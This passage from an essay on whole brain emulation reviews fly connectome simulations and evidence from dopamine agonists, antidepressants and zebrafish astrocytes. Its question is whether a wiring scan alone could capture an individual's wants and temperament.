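| Activity of receptor neurons | Choice of odour | 35 | 3.1% (not significant) |

The result for synapses is uncertain. Churgin and colleagues built their prediction on 22 of the 53 flies and tested it on the other 31, where it explained 7.8% of the variation, which could easily have been chance. Odour preferences are harder to measure than paths because they are less stable. After correcting for this, the researchers estimated that synapse density might explain 15% of the lasting preference (plausible range 0% to 74%) and that activity might explain 46% (6% to 90%).

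Their simulation makes the synaptic explanation more believable. They modelled the fly's first smell centre, with 3,062 neurons wired according to a connectome, and then varied the model at random in different ways. Changing which receptor neurons fed into the centre, or the density of their synapses, produced differences between simulated flies much like those between real ones, but varying the neurons that carry signals within the centre did not.

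Activity predicted choices better than synapse density did, as expected if the synapses account for only part of the difference. Seung and Hayworth could fairly answer that measuring one protein in a few spots falls far short of a full scan. The same paper reports, however, that dopamine and serotonin affect how widely flies differ in their odour preferences. It also cites other links between wiring and individual behaviour, such as whether a fly tends to turn left or right and how soon it takes flight. In males, the number of synapses between two kinds of neuron correlates with how much a fly sings while courting. Of these examples, this is perhaps the most like a difference in how strongly an animal wants something.

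### A fly brain made of identical neurons

Another way to find out what wiring contributes is to run it. Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024), in *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, turned the connectome of an adult fly's brain into a working model of about 127,400 neurons and 50 million synapses. In terms of Sandberg and Bostrom's ladder it is a simple level 4 model, and every neuron in it follows the same two equations:

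*dv*/*dt* = (*g* − (*v* − *V*₀)) / *T*

*dg*/*dt* = −*g* / *τ*

Here *v* is the neuron's voltage, *V*₀ its resting value of −52 millivolts, and *g* its input. Without input, the voltage drifts back to rest with a time constant *T* of 20 milliseconds, while *g* fades with a time constant *τ* of 5 milliseconds. When another neuron fires, *g* rises by 0.275 millivolts for each synapse between the two if the sender is excitatory, and falls by the same amount if it is inhibitory. A neuron that reaches −45 millivolts fires and resets. To fire from rest, a neuron must receive a spike through about 160 excitatory synapses at once, or repeated spikes through fewer.

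The researchers took the number of synapses from the scan, and software predicted which transmitter each neuron uses. They gave every neuron the same voltages and time constants, taken from earlier work on flies, and adjusted only one number themselves, the 0.275 millivolts. The model is even less detailed than the one Seung and Hayworth have in mind, because it ignores all differences between cell types except their transmitter.

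When a hungry fly tastes sugar, it extends its proboscis, the tube it feeds through. In the model, activating the sugar-sensing neurons made the motor neuron that lifts the proboscis fire. Activating them on one side had more effect on the motor neuron on the opposite side, which is consistent with the way a real fly bends its proboscis towards food. The motor neuron fired in every run with the wiring intact, but in only 1 of 100 runs when the researchers randomly shuffled the connection strengths.

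In living flies, the team used light to activate 106 types of cell in the feeding region. The model had predicted that 11 of these types could lift the proboscis, and 10 did. So did 4 of the 95 types it had predicted would not. The model was therefore right about 101 of the 106 types, but guessing "no effect" every time would have been right about 92. Of all 164 predictions the team could test, 91% were correct. Excluding these 106, 84% were correct.

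A more impressive prediction went against earlier research, which had suggested that a little-understood group of taste neurons attracts flies to mild salt. In the model, these neurons inhibited feeding, but not enough to stop a fly from eating strong sugar, whereas bitter-sensing neurons could stop it completely. Experiments with real flies confirmed both predictions. A wiring diagram with identical neurons was therefore enough to predict how two kinds of aversion affect a fly's attraction to sugar.

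In tests on grooming, the model also identified the known neurons that make a fly clean its antennae when something disturbs them. It correctly predicted that one set of touch neurons would strongly activate a key cell while another set, also wired to it, would not. Wiring may explain much more of this behaviour. Calle-Schuler, Santana-Cruz and colleagues (2026), in *A comprehensive mechanosensory connectome reveals a somatotopically organized neural circuit architecture*, used an electron microscope reconstruction of a fly brain to study how a fly aims its cleaning movements at the part of its head that was touched.

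Usnea, a cell type that strongly affects feeding in real flies, had no important role in the model. When the researchers disabled a gene needed for making neuropeptides, and did so only in Usnea cells, the effect on feeding was the same as silencing the cells, so Usnea probably works through a neuropeptide. The model leaves out neuropeptides, electrical junctions and neurons that signal without spikes. It also assumes that every neuron is silent until something excites it.

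The model also lacks hunger. Earlier experiments by some of the same researchers showed that hunger acts mainly on the sugar-sensing neurons and some of the cells they contact, and that thirst changes how the water-sensing neurons respond. A modeller can imitate hunger by making the sugar neurons fire faster, and the rest of the circuit will respond sensibly. But the modeller has to decide when the fly is hungry, because nothing in the model uses up energy or registers a meal. The simulated proboscis response to sugar therefore stays the same no matter how much sugar the model has already been given.

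### Training a model to fill the gaps

Lappalainen, Tschopp and colleagues handled unknown properties of neurons differently in *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system* (2024). They modelled 45,669 neurons in the part of the fly's visual system that detects motion. Many neurons in this region don't spike, so the model neurons don't either, and they pass on signals that grow with voltage. The connectome fixed which neurons connect and through how many synapses. That left 734 unknown numbers, such as how quickly each of 64 cell types reacts and how strong a single synapse is between a given pair of types.

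To find these numbers, the researchers trained the model to detect motion in film clips, as engineers would train an artificial neural network, without using recordings of brain activity. They repeated the training 50 times from different starting points and compared the ten best versions with 26 published studies of real flies. The typical prediction among the ten was correct for all 32 cell types whose preference between brightening and dimming light was known. In the trained models, T4 and T5 cells also responded to movement in particular directions, as they do in real flies. Versions with the same wiring but random values for the unknown numbers predicted the light preferences correctly but did poorly on direction.

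Yet the wiring and the task together allowed more than one solution. In some of the 50 models, a type of T4 cell responded to upward movement, as it does in real flies. In others it responded to downward movement, and in a third group it had no preferred direction. The upward group performed best on average, but its error was less than half a percent smaller than the downward group's. If researchers measure this cell type's preferred direction in a living fly and keep only the models that match, those models also get two of its input cells right.

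That is encouraging for emulation, because a few recordings can resolve much of the uncertainty. It also suggests a difficulty with motivation, because there is no correct level of craving for a drink against which to check a model of a person. A model of motion vision can be checked against a correct answer, and the vision of any fly that sees well is close to it.

Lappalainen and colleagues assumed that the circuit repeats perfectly across the eye and built their wiring diagram by tiling one local pattern. This removes the kind of irregularities that make one fly walk a straighter path than another, but they were not trying to copy an individual.

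Wiring can also suggest what cells do without training a model. *Predicting visual function by interpreting a neuronal wiring diagram* (Seung, 2024) proposes, from connections alone, that six types of cell in the fly's visual system help it perceive shapes, as a hypothesis for others to test. Like the motion model, this hypothesis concerns what flies in general can see.

### Whether newer models copy an individual

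Zanichelli and colleagues report in their survey that, by 2025, simulated worms with bodies and surroundings could reproduce basic behaviours. Models of larval zebrafish could hold their gaze steady or follow a moving scene. Work on mice and people was still aimed at showing that large simulations are possible. They scored models on ten features, and none scored highly on all of them. Most models left out neuromodulation.

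Recent worm models use the atlas of measured signals. *A data-driven biology-based network model reproduces C. elegans premotor neural dynamics* simulates a core group of neurons that switch the worm between moving forward and reversing, and compares the simulated responses to stimulation with the measured ones. Without stimulation, the simulated network settles into a state that favours moving forward. This is a kind of bias, but it belongs to the network in general rather than to a particular worm. *Synchronization properties in C. elegans* grouped the worm's neurons by how they fire together in a simulation, and the groups differed from those found in the measured signals. The paper lists signalling outside synapses among its simulation's omissions.

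In March 2026 the company Eon Systems showed the fly model, a simulated brain of 139,255 neurons, controlling a virtual body that walked and cleaned its antennae. Nexithon Technologies' *The Fly in the Machine* (2026) reports that its behaviour is 91% accurate, but that number probably comes from Shiu and colleagues' tests of neurons, not from comparing the virtual fly with a real one. The simulated brain's connections cannot change, so the virtual fly cannot learn.

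In September 2026, the Janelia research campus, with help from Google, released the wiring of a male fly's whole central nervous system, about 166,700 neurons. Within days, hobbyists had connected it to video games, and clips of flies playing Doom and the rhythm game Beat Saber spread online. The neuroscientist Patrick Mineault examined how these demonstrations worked in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* (2026) and concluded that nobody had uploaded a fly. Most of the demonstrations with available code did not run the whole way from sensation to movement. The Beat Saber fly had trained heavily on one song, made little use of what it saw, and could not play other songs.

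The largest such project in mice combined wiring with activity in the same animal. *Functional connectomics spanning multiple areas of mouse visual cortex* describes a cubic millimetre of brain in which researchers recorded neurons while the mouse watched videos and later mapped their connections. They trained a neural network to predict the cells' responses to what the mouse saw. They also found that neurons that respond to similar things connect more often than others, across different layers and visual areas. This is the right kind of data about an individual, but it covers only a small piece of the brain, one that deals with sight.

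None of these models reproduces the preferences of one particular animal. The direct test would be to scan two animals whose preferences are already known. This requires structural and functional data from the same individual, which Zanichelli and colleagues call exceptionally rare. Cost is one reason. Recent zebrafish projects cost about $100 per reconstructed neuron, and at that price two complete fly brains would cost around $28 million.

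A cheaper version of the test may be feasible. The smell centre that Churgin and colleagues simulated has about 3,000 neurons, so reconstructing it would cost about $300,000 per fly at the same rate. Researchers could record the odour preferences of ten flies, scan only this region in each, and run all ten models with the same generic neurons. If the models' responses ranked the flies in the right order, the wiring view would have passed its first real test on something like a preference. If the rankings were no better than chance, the differences between flies would have to come from the chemistry, finer details of the cells, or elsewhere in the brain.

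### A reflex, a bias and an appetite

Nearly all flies reflexively extend the proboscis towards sugar. A model built from one connectome and generic neurons predicts such behaviour mostly correctly, and it hardly matters which fly the connectome came from. This success is therefore only weak evidence that a model could copy a particular person. Two people would both pull their hands away from a hot stove, and an emulation of either would do the same even if researchers had mixed up their scans.

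The width of a fly's path is a lasting bias that depends heavily on the individual fly's wiring. Some human traits could also come from accidents of development that leave one brain wired slightly differently from another. A scan would preserve those differences even if nobody knew they existed. But lasting biases do not always come from wiring. Other researchers have linked stable differences in how individual worms forage to serotonin, and have found that serotonin and dopamine regulate how young zebrafish startle. Nobody can tell from behaviour alone which kind of cause a bias has. A person's readiness to worry might come from wiring, from chemicals such as serotonin, or from both.

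Fixed wiring cannot explain why appetite rises and falls, just as it cannot explain thirst in mice. A scan of a fly's brain would show a circuit that can lead the fly to eat sugar or ignore it, but anyone emulating the fly would still have to find out which state it was in when it died and what would have switched it to the other.

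## Neuromodulators and glia: how wants change while the wiring stays the same

An emulation with generic chemistry might copy a person well enough, or it might want the wrong things. We have no emulation to test this on, but some medicines make a comparable change in living people by altering the effect of one neuromodulator while, at first, leaving the connectome as it was. If such a drug changes what patients want, an emulation with a similar error in its chemistry would probably go wrong in a similar way, however accurate its wiring.

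The clearest example is a group of drugs for Parkinson's disease that can make people gamble, shop or seek sex compulsively.

### Compulsions that begin with a prescription

In Parkinson's disease the brain gradually loses dopamine, which it needs to control movement. Doctors can prescribe levodopa, which the brain converts into dopamine, or a dopamine agonist, which activates dopamine receptors directly. Some patients who take agonists develop an impulse control disorder. They cannot resist urges to gamble, buy things, eat or pursue sex in ways that harm them or their families.

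The best-known survey of the problem, which Weintraub and colleagues published in 2010, covered 3,090 patients with Parkinson's disease. NEJM Clinician's *More data on dopamine agonist–associated impulse control disorders in patients with Parkinson disease* reports that the researchers picked patients at random from those visiting specialist clinics in the United States and Canada, and that a drug manufacturer supported the work. A German guideline, *Diagnostics and treatment of impulse control disorders, psychosis and delirium*, calls it the largest such study to date and reports that 14% of the patients had an impulse control disorder and a third of those had more than one. *Evaluating impulse control disorders in people with Parkinson's disease* gives a rate of 17% for patients taking dopamine agonists. The rate was about 7% among those not taking one.

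Other studies give very different figures. *Clinical aspects of impulsive-compulsive behaviors under dopaminergic treatment* (Wolfschlag, Ståhl and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 349 of them, including a French study of 12,000 patients. Most estimates fell between 15% and 35%, but they ranged from about 6% in East Asia to over 50% elsewhere.

A one-time survey misses people who have already recovered and people who have yet to develop a problem. Corvol and colleagues (2018), in *Longitudinal analysis of impulse control disorders in Parkinson disease*, therefore interviewed 411 patients every year for up to five years. Of the 306 who had no impulse control disorder at the start, an estimated 46% developed one within five years. The estimate was 52% for those who had ever taken an agonist and 12% for those who never had. The study recorded 94 new cases, or 31% of the 306, but the estimate is higher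 because it accounts for the many patients who were not followed for the full five years. The participants were fairly young, with an average age of 62, according to the American Academy of Neurology's *Half of Those on Parkinson's Drugs May Develop Impulse Control Problems* (2018). Younger patients are more prone to these disorders, so the true rate may be lower.

Parkinson's disease itself does not seem to cause impulse control problems. *Screening for impulse control symptoms in patients with de novo Parkinson disease* compared 143 healthy people with 168 newly diagnosed patients who had not begun treatment. Gambling problems affected 1.2% of the patients and 0.7% of the healthy group, and compulsive sexual behaviour affected 4.2% of the patients and 3.5% of the healthy group. Binge eating was more common in the healthy group.

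Doctors also give agonists to people with pituitary tumours. Bilbao, Serralunga and colleagues (2026), in *A systematic review and meta-analysis on impulse-control disorders*, combined ten studies of such patients and found that the odds of an impulse-control disorder were 2.4 times as high in patients on agonists as in people not taking them. The odds of compulsive sexual behaviour were three times as high. The increase for gambling was smaller and could have been due to chance. Nearly all these studies compared groups that may have differed in other ways too, so each is weak evidence on its own.

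The drugs are very probably the cause, although none of this evidence comes from a randomised trial. Untreated patients look much like healthy people, the same drugs have similar effects in a different illness, and Corvol and colleagues found more disorders at higher doses and after longer use.

### Neurons for and against an action

The striatum, the main input region of the basal ganglia, helps determine which of several possible actions a person takes. It contains one population of neurons that carries D1 receptors and promotes actions, and another that carries D2 receptors and suppresses them. Dopamine makes the D1 neurons more active and the D2 neurons less active, so extra dopamine favors action.

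Dopamine also affects learning. Dopamine neurons fire a burst when an outcome is better than expected and fire less when it is worse. A burst strengthens the synapses that were driving D1 neurons, and a drop in firing strengthens those that were driving D2 neurons. Over time, the synapses onto D1 neurons come to reflect what was good about an action, and those onto D2 neurons what was bad. Experiments in mice have confirmed part of this. When researchers used light to activate D1 neurons just after a mouse did something, the mouse repeated the action later, while activating D2 neurons made it avoid the action.

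Pramipexole and ropinirole, the agonists with the highest risk of compulsions, act mainly on D2 receptors and the closely related D3 receptors. They should therefore quieten the neurons that restrain action. They may also interfere with learning from losses. A drug in the bloodstream keeps activating receptors while the brain's own dopamine dips, so the D2 neurons can fail to detect the dip, and the gambler learns less from a lost bet than they should.

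A drug that replaces the dopamine lost in Parkinson's can cause excessive wanting. A common explanation is that the disease affects the striatum unevenly. The parts that control movement lose their dopamine first, while those that respond to reward keep more of theirs, so a dose that restores movement can overstimulate the reward circuits. The same thing could happen in an emulation if its builders chose a single dopamine setting for the whole brain and adjusted it until the emulated person walked normally.

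### A preference that flips without any learning

Collins and Frank (2014), in *Opponent Actor Learning (OpAL)*, turned this account into a mathematical model. The appeal of an option is

*a*×*G* − *b*×*N*

Here *G* is the learned weight for the option and *N* is the learned weight against it. The multipliers *a* and *b* set how much each weight counts at the moment of choice. More dopamine raises *a* and lowers *b*.

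Suppose a woman can either gamble or take a small, safe reward. She has won and lost a lot by gambling, so both of the gamble's weights are high.

| Option | *G* | *N* | Appeal when *a* = *b* = 1 | Appeal when *a* = 1.2 and *b* = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gamble | 3 | 2.5 | 0.5 | 1.6 |
| Safe reward | 1 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 1.0 |

Under ordinary conditions she prefers the safe reward, by 0.75 to 0.5, but with more dopamine she prefers the gamble, by 1.6 to 1.0. She has learned nothing new about either option and would describe her past wins and losses the same way.

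Choices in the model are partly random. If *d* is the gamble's value minus the safe reward's value, the probability of gambling is 1/(1 + *e*^(−*d*)). The change in dopamine raises this probability from 44% to 65%, which an observer might not notice from a handful of her choices.

Her preference can flip after a much smaller change. If *a* = 1 + *ρ* and *b* = 1 − *ρ*, where *ρ* stands for the state of the dopamine system, the gamble's lead is 4.25*ρ* − 0.25, which becomes positive once *ρ* passes about 0.06. For a person this evenly balanced between two options, a 6% error in each multiplier would reverse the preference.

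*G* and *N* are the strengths of synapses between the cortex and the two populations of striatal neurons. A scan could estimate these from synapse size. The multipliers depend on how much dopamine is present and how strongly the receptors respond, neither of which the wiring diagram shows directly. An emulator could recover everything this woman has learned about gambling and still produce a copy that gambles when she would not.

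The wiring could still determine *ρ* indirectly. *On the normative advantages of dopamine and striatal opponency for learning and choice* (Jaskir, Frank and Liljeholm, 2023) presents a later version of the model, in which the dopamine state rises when recent choices have often been rewarded and falls when they have rarely been rewarded. The brain has to keep track of those rewards somehow. If neurons do it, an emulation with the right wiring would produce much of the right dopamine signal by itself, and the emulator would need to know only how strongly each cell responds to that signal.

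### How well the model fits real choices

Compulsions that develop over years of treatment are poor evidence that wiring stays the same, because patients keep learning during those years. Short experiments are better evidence. In one that Collins and Frank describe, patients with Parkinson's learned the values of options before researchers changed their medication. Patients on medication were better at choosing between rewarding options than between unpleasant ones, even though the drug had not affected what they learned.

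Jaskir and colleagues discuss another experiment, in which people chose between a guaranteed amount of money and a gamble with a 50% chance of winning. Levodopa made them gamble more when they could only win or break even, but not when they could lose money. The simple formula above doesn't explain this difference by itself, because in it more dopamine makes any risky option more attractive. Jaskir and colleagues could reproduce the difference by letting the dopamine state change with the prospects on offer. The researchers who ran the experiment had instead attributed it to a stronger tendency to approach potential rewards.

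The most direct evidence comes from an experiment in which Zalocusky and colleagues let rats choose between a small certain reward and a gamble with the same average payoff. After a rat lost a gamble, its D2 neurons were more active the next time it had to decide. When the researchers activated these neurons with light just as the rat was deciding, it became more likely to choose the certain reward. The effect began too quickly to depend on new wiring.

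The rats that usually preferred to gamble changed their behaviour, while those that already played safe carried on as before. The same change in brain activity can therefore alter one animal's choices but not another's, depending on how willing each already was to take risks.

Jaskir and colleagues simulated the two kinds of rat by changing only the baseline value of *ρ*, which they set to 0.85 for the gamblers and −0.75 for the cautious rats. The simulated animals behaved much like the real ones. If real rats differ in this way, a lasting difference in temperament could come from chemistry that a wiring scan would miss. But the researchers chose those baselines to fit the rats' behaviour and did not measure them in the rats' brains. Different learned weights might produce the same pattern.

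Some findings do not fit the model so well. *Levodopa does not affect expression of reinforcement learning in older adults* reports that the drug did not change how older people used what they had learned. Corvol and colleagues also found no strong link between levodopa and compulsions, although levodopa raises dopamine. A model with a single dopamine level cannot explain why agonists are so much riskier than levodopa. This is probably because agonists favour particular receptors. If so, an emulator would need to represent which types of receptor each cell carries as well as how much dopamine reaches it.

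### When patients stop taking the drug

The usual treatment is to reduce the agonist or stop it. The American Academy of Neurology reports that 30 patients in Corvol's study stopped taking their agonists after developing a disorder. Their compulsions faded gradually, and half were free of them after a year. *The Parkinson's Real-World Impact Assessment (PRISM) Study*, a European survey, found that most of these behaviours were more common in people taking agonists than in people who had stopped.

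Wirth, Goetsch and colleagues report worse outcomes in *Prognosis of impulse control disorders in Parkinson's disease*. More than half of their 78 patients with compulsions still had them about four years later. But doctors chose to withdraw the agonist from only about a fifth of these patients, so the result mostly concerns people who stayed on treatment.

Many people recover, which is good evidence that the chemistry was maintaining their compulsions. But their slow recovery suggests that something else had also changed. These drugs leave the body within days, so if they affected only *a* and *b*, the compulsion should disappear about as quickly, yet half the patients still had it after a year.

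The opponent model offers one explanation. After each outcome, the weights change as follows:

*G* becomes *G* + *α*×*G*×*δ*

*N* becomes *N* − *α*×*N*×*δ*

Here *δ* is how much better the outcome was than expected, and *α* is the speed of learning. Suppose *α* is 0.1 and the woman in the example loses five bets, each with a *δ* of −1. Her weight against gambling should rise from 2.5 to about 4, but it stays at 2.5 if a drug keeps her D2 neurons from detecting the dips in dopamine. When she stops the drug, *a* and *b* return to 1, but the weight is still 2.5, and she may have to lose more bets before it rises to where it should be. Changes in the number of receptors could also delay recovery.

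An emulation with the wrong receptor settings would have the same problem. If its owners found and corrected the error after a year, the emulation would keep whatever it had learned during that year.

### Why most patients do not change radically

At any given time, about five out of six patients on agonists have no impulse control disorder. After five years, nearly half of those who have taken an agonist have never developed the disorder. These patients take a drug strong enough to change how they move, yet they still want more or less what they wanted before. People can evidently tolerate a sizeable disturbance of one neuromodulator.

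The opponent model suggests why. Suppose another woman has the same weights as the first, except that her weight against gambling is 4. With *a* and *b* at 1, the safe reward scores 0.75 and the gamble scores −1. When the drug changes *a* to 1.2 and *b* to 0.8, the scores become 1.0 and 0.4. Her chance of gambling rises from 15% to 35%, but she still prefers the safe reward. In the model, the drug can reverse a person's preference only if they were already close to indifferent between the options.

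Patients' histories fit this to some extent. Wolfschlag and colleagues list younger age at the onset of Parkinson's as a well-established risk factor, and some studies also found more compulsions in people with past alcohol or drug problems or a family history of gambling. Men are more likely to develop compulsive sexual behavior or gambling, and women seem more likely to shop or eat compulsively. The drug seems to strengthen whichever temptation a person was already least able to resist.

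This makes average accuracy a poor guide to whether an emulation is safe to rely on. Generic dopamine settings might work well for most people and badly for a minority, and copying the former drinker this way would be much riskier than copying someone who had never cared for alcohol. If errors in copying had the same effect as an agonist, about one emulation in six would have a compulsion at any given time. That may be acceptable in a workforce that other people can supervise, but it would be alarming in a small group of emulations meant to hold power because the originals were trustworthy.

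The published rates may also understate how many people change. Diagnosis requires harm, so a man who just becomes keener on shopping does not count, and patients often fail to mention the problem. In a Swiss study that Wolfschlag and colleagues cite, relatives reported excessive sexual behaviour in 55% of patients, but only 17% of the patients reported it themselves. An emulation could likewise say honestly that it felt like its old self when its wants had changed.

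Tolerance of an agonist also doesn't imply tolerance of every chemical error, because an agonist acts on one family of receptors while the rest of the brain's chemistry remains the patient's own. An emulation built on generic values could have small errors in 200 neuromodulators at once. These errors might partly cancel out, or several might push the same want in the same direction.

### Serotonin and the personality test

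Dopamine agonists cause striking changes in a minority of patients. Antidepressants seem to cause milder changes in many more people. *Personality Change During Depression Treatment* (Tang et al., 2009) reports a randomised trial of 240 adults with depression. In the trial, 120 received paroxetine, which makes more serotonin available between cells. Another 60 received a placebo, and the other 60 had cognitive therapy, which teaches people to question their gloomy thoughts.

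Participants completed a personality test that measured neuroticism (a tendency to worry and feel distress) and extraversion (which includes sociability and cheerfulness). These traits usually change little in adults. People who took paroxetine became less neurotic and more extraverted. Their neuroticism changed 6.8 times as much, and their extraversion 3.5 times as much, as in placebo patients whose depression had improved by the same amount.

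Those multiples make the drug's effect look larger than it was, because the placebo group's personality scores hardly changed. But the placebo patients became much less depressed without becoming noticeably less neurotic, so the drug's effect on personality was not just a result of feeling better.

Paroxetine takes weeks to work, and synapses can change in that time, so the trial does not prove that serotonin altered personality while the wiring stayed the same. The therapy group also changed more than the placebo group, presumably through learning, so apparently either the drug or learning can shift a trait like neuroticism. All the participants were depressed and rated themselves.

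Still, the trial makes it likely that an emulation with the wrong serotonin settings would differ from the original in temperament. Suppose the emulated mother worried less about her son than the original did. She would still remember and love him, and she might be happier, which friends might call an improvement. But she would give different answers about which risks he should take, and anyone who had chosen to rely on the original's caution would no longer get it from the copy.

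### How a fish gives up

Glia, like neurons, carry receptors for neuromodulators, so drugs that act on those receptors may affect glia too. Experiments on zebrafish show how much can depend on glia.

Mu and colleagues (2019), in *Glia Accumulate Evidence that Actions Are Futile and Suppress Unsuccessful Behavior*, kept larval zebrafish in one place in a virtual environment, where each attempt to swim moved the scenery as if the fish had travelled forward. When the researchers stopped the scenery from responding, the fish kept trying for some tens of seconds, then gave up and stayed passive for about as long before trying again.

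Zebrafish larvae are transparent, so the team could watch cells throughout the brain. Neurons that release noradrenaline, a neuromodulator linked to alertness, responded when an attempt to swim failed. Each failure also raised calcium in nearby astrocytes, and the calcium built up as the failures continued, giving the astrocytes a running count of them. The researchers destroyed cells in some fish and artificially activated them in others, which established that the noradrenaline neurons drive the astrocytes and that the astrocytes then stop the swimming.

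In 2025, three papers in *Science* filled in how astrocytes affect neurons. Chen and colleagues, in *Norepinephrine changes behavioral state through astroglial purinergic signaling*, traced the steps in zebrafish:

1. Failed swimming makes neurons release noradrenaline, which quickly excites the swimming circuits.
2. The noradrenaline also acts on astrocytes, which release ATP, a molecule better known as the cell's fuel.
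3. Outside the cells, ATP turns into adenosine.
4. Adenosine activates receptors on neurons in the hindbrain, and the fish stops swimming.

A model with noradrenaline and neurons but no astrocytes would reproduce only the first of these effects. The simulated fish would try harder after each failure, and nothing in this pathway would make it give up.

*Norepinephrine signals through astrocytes to modulate synapses*, by Lefton and colleagues, describes a similar pathway in mice. Noradrenaline weakens certain synapses by acting on astrocytes, rather than directly on neurons as neuroscientists had assumed. The effect persisted when noradrenaline could not act through receptors on neurons, and it disappeared when the researchers removed the receptors from astrocytes. *GPCR signaling gates astrocyte responsiveness to neurotransmitters and control of neuronal activity*, by Guttenplan and colleagues,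 reports that in fruit flies, chemicals related to noradrenaline determine whether astrocytes respond to other transmitters, and that astrocytes from mammals have the same kind of switch.

Persistence is part of motivation. Two people may want the same job equally but differ in how many rejections they can take before they stop applying. The experiments show that an emulation without astrocytes could lack a normal response to failure, and that adding noradrenaline to the neurons alone would not supply it. Nobody has shown that astrocytes explain differences in persistence between people, or even between individual fish.

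### What glia would add to the cost

In 2008, Sandberg and Bostrom rated glia as only possibly necessary for brain emulation. They already knew that calcium waves spread through networks of glia, that glia can excite or inhibit nearby neurons, and that neuromodulators affect glial calcium. They reasoned that if glia turned out to process information in fine detail, an emulation would have to include them like neurons and would need at least ten times as much storage.

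They expected the computing power needed to rise far less. Glial calcium changes over seconds, while a neuron's spike lasts about a millisecond, so a computer could update the glia much less often. If the glial model held ten times as much data as the neuron model, but the computer updated it ten times a second rather than a thousand, the glia would add only about 10% to the computing.

A simpler description may be enough for some purposes. To imitate the zebrafish, one could replace the detailed chemistry of an astrocyte with a single number that rises by 1 after each failure and loses a tenth of its value between attempts. A fish that gives up when the number reaches 6 would do so after its ninth failure. Replacing the chemistry in this way would be an example of scale separation.

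The simulation would need a fairly accurate rate of fading. If the number fades by 15% between attempts, the simulated fish gives up after the fifteenth failure. If it fades by 20%, the number can never exceed 5, so the fish never gives up. A modeller could find the right rate by watching other fish, as long as the rate is similar across fish.

### Reading receptors from a scan

Zanichelli and colleagues point out that electron microscopy reveals little about which receptors a synapse has, so receptor numbers remain the individual difference that a wiring scan would be most likely to miss.

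The wiring gives some clues about a neuron's receptors. D1 and D2 neurons in the striatum send their fibres to different places, so an emulator could trace the fibres to identify which type of dopamine receptor a neuron mainly carries, but not how many it has. Synapse size is less help here than it is with fast signals, because dopamine spreads beyond the synapse that releases it. Sandberg and Bostrom cite simulations in which a single release remained detectable up to 20 micrometres away. A dopamine receptor can therefore respond without sitting at a dopamine synapse, so there may be no synapse for an emulator to measure.

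Expansion microscopy, the tissue-swelling method in Dalrymple's plan, is more promising. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, it shows the wiring while keeping labels on chosen proteins in place, and it may be cheaper than electron microscopy for mammal brains. In principle, researchers could read both the synapses and the receptors from the same piece of tissue. Most existing connectomes contain little of this molecular information, and nobody has scanned a whole mammal brain this way.

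The number of labels could become a problem. The human genome encodes about 800 receptors of the main slow type. Sandberg and Bostrom note that roughly half serve the senses, which leaves about 400 that might respond to the brain's own signals. An emulator could begin with the receptors for dopamine, serotonin, noradrenaline and other neuromodulators known to affect mood. Counting a cell's receptors would also not be quite enough to predict how strongly it responds, because some receptors lie inside the cell, where they cannot bind a signal from outside, and others may be temporarily insensitive.

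Doctors can already measure some receptors in living people. In positron emission tomography, they give a patient a weakly radioactive tracer that binds to a particular receptor, such as the dopamine D2 receptor, and a scanner detects where the tracer collects. Each point in the image averages over many thousands of cells. Dopamine competes with the tracer for the same receptors, so a low reading can mean few receptors or a lot of dopamine. But a scan taken before death could at least show whether a detailed model built afterwards had roughly the right number of receptors in each region.

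### Individual, generic or changing

The three questions about each ingredient now have answers, some firmer than others.

| Ingredient | Measure it in this person? | Would a generic value do? | Must it keep changing? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons that release neuromodulators, and where their fibres go | Yes, and a wiring scan can do it | Only for the overall plan | Slowly, as fibres and synapses change |
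| Amount of each neuromodulator at the time of the scan | Probably not | Yes, as a starting value | Yes, from moment to moment |
| Number and type of receptors on each cell | Probably, at least in circuits for reward and mood | For many people, but not reliably | Yes, over days and weeks |
| What a receptor does inside the cell | Probably not | Probably, for each cell type | The reactions must run, but the rules can stay the same |
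| Astrocytes | Their positions, perhaps; no evidence yet for more | Probably, for how they respond | Yes, over seconds |
| Medicines the person takes | Yes, from medical records | No | Yes, as each dose wears off |

The scan can reasonably omit neuromodulator levels because the emulated neurons will release more neuromodulators once they are running. Scanning would probably lose this information anyway. Sandberg and Bostrom list diffusing neuromodulators among the short-lived details that scanning may destroy, and think the likely result is amnesia for the period just before the scan.

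Medicines are easy to overlook when emulating a brain. Pramipexole, for example, can cause compulsive gambling. If a man took up gambling after years on the drug and his brain was scanned while he was still taking it, his emulation would begin without the drug unless someone simulated that too. His family would have to decide whether they wanted the man they had known recently or the one he might become again without the drug, because the scan would not determine which to choose.

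The answer is least certain for receptors. We know from drugs that changing receptor activity can alter a person's wants, but not how much receptor numbers naturally vary between people, or whether that variation is large enough to have similar effects. If healthy people differ by much less than an agonist's effect, generic values could be safe for nearly everyone. If they differ by as much, using the average value would affect some people as much as starting or stopping a drug.

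Researchers could help decide this by sorting rats into gamblers and cautious animals, as Zalocusky and colleagues did, and then using expansion microscopy to measure both the synapses and the D2 receptors in each animal's striatum. If the synapses alone predicted which rats had gambled, generic receptor values would look much safer to use in an emulation. If prediction also required each rat's own receptor counts, a wiring scan would miss part of what makes some rats bolder than others.

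## Hormones and gene expression: whether the body and the cell's interior must be included

The number of receptors on a neuron depends on which genes the neuron has been expressing, and hormones from the blood can change this. An emulation may therefore need a model of the body's chemistry and some account of gene expression inside the cell for receptor numbers to change realistically after the scan.

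Steroid hormones such as testosterone, estradiol and progesterone link the body to the cell's interior most directly, because they act largely by switching genes on and off.

### From the bloodstream to a changed circuit

1. A gland releases the hormone into the blood. The ovaries, for example, release estradiol and progesterone.
2. Steroids dissolve in fat, so they pass from the blood into the brain and through the membranes of its cells.
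3. Inside some cells, the hormone binds to a matching receptor.
4. The hormone and receptor together attach to the cell's DNA and change how much the cell uses particular genes. *Neural basis for behavioral plasticity during the parental life-stage transition in mice* reports that estrogen affects numerous genes in this way.
5. The cell makes more of some proteins and less of others. It may produce more of an ion channel that keeps it quiet, or grow new spines where other neurons can form synapses.
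6. The circuit now responds differently to the same signals, sometimes long after the hormone has gone.

An emulation might not have to simulate every step by which a hormone changes a cell, which would take a level 7 model. If a hormone reliably adds synapses to one type of cell, the emulation could use a rule to calculate the number of synapses directly from the amount of hormone.

### Pregnancy and the care of pups

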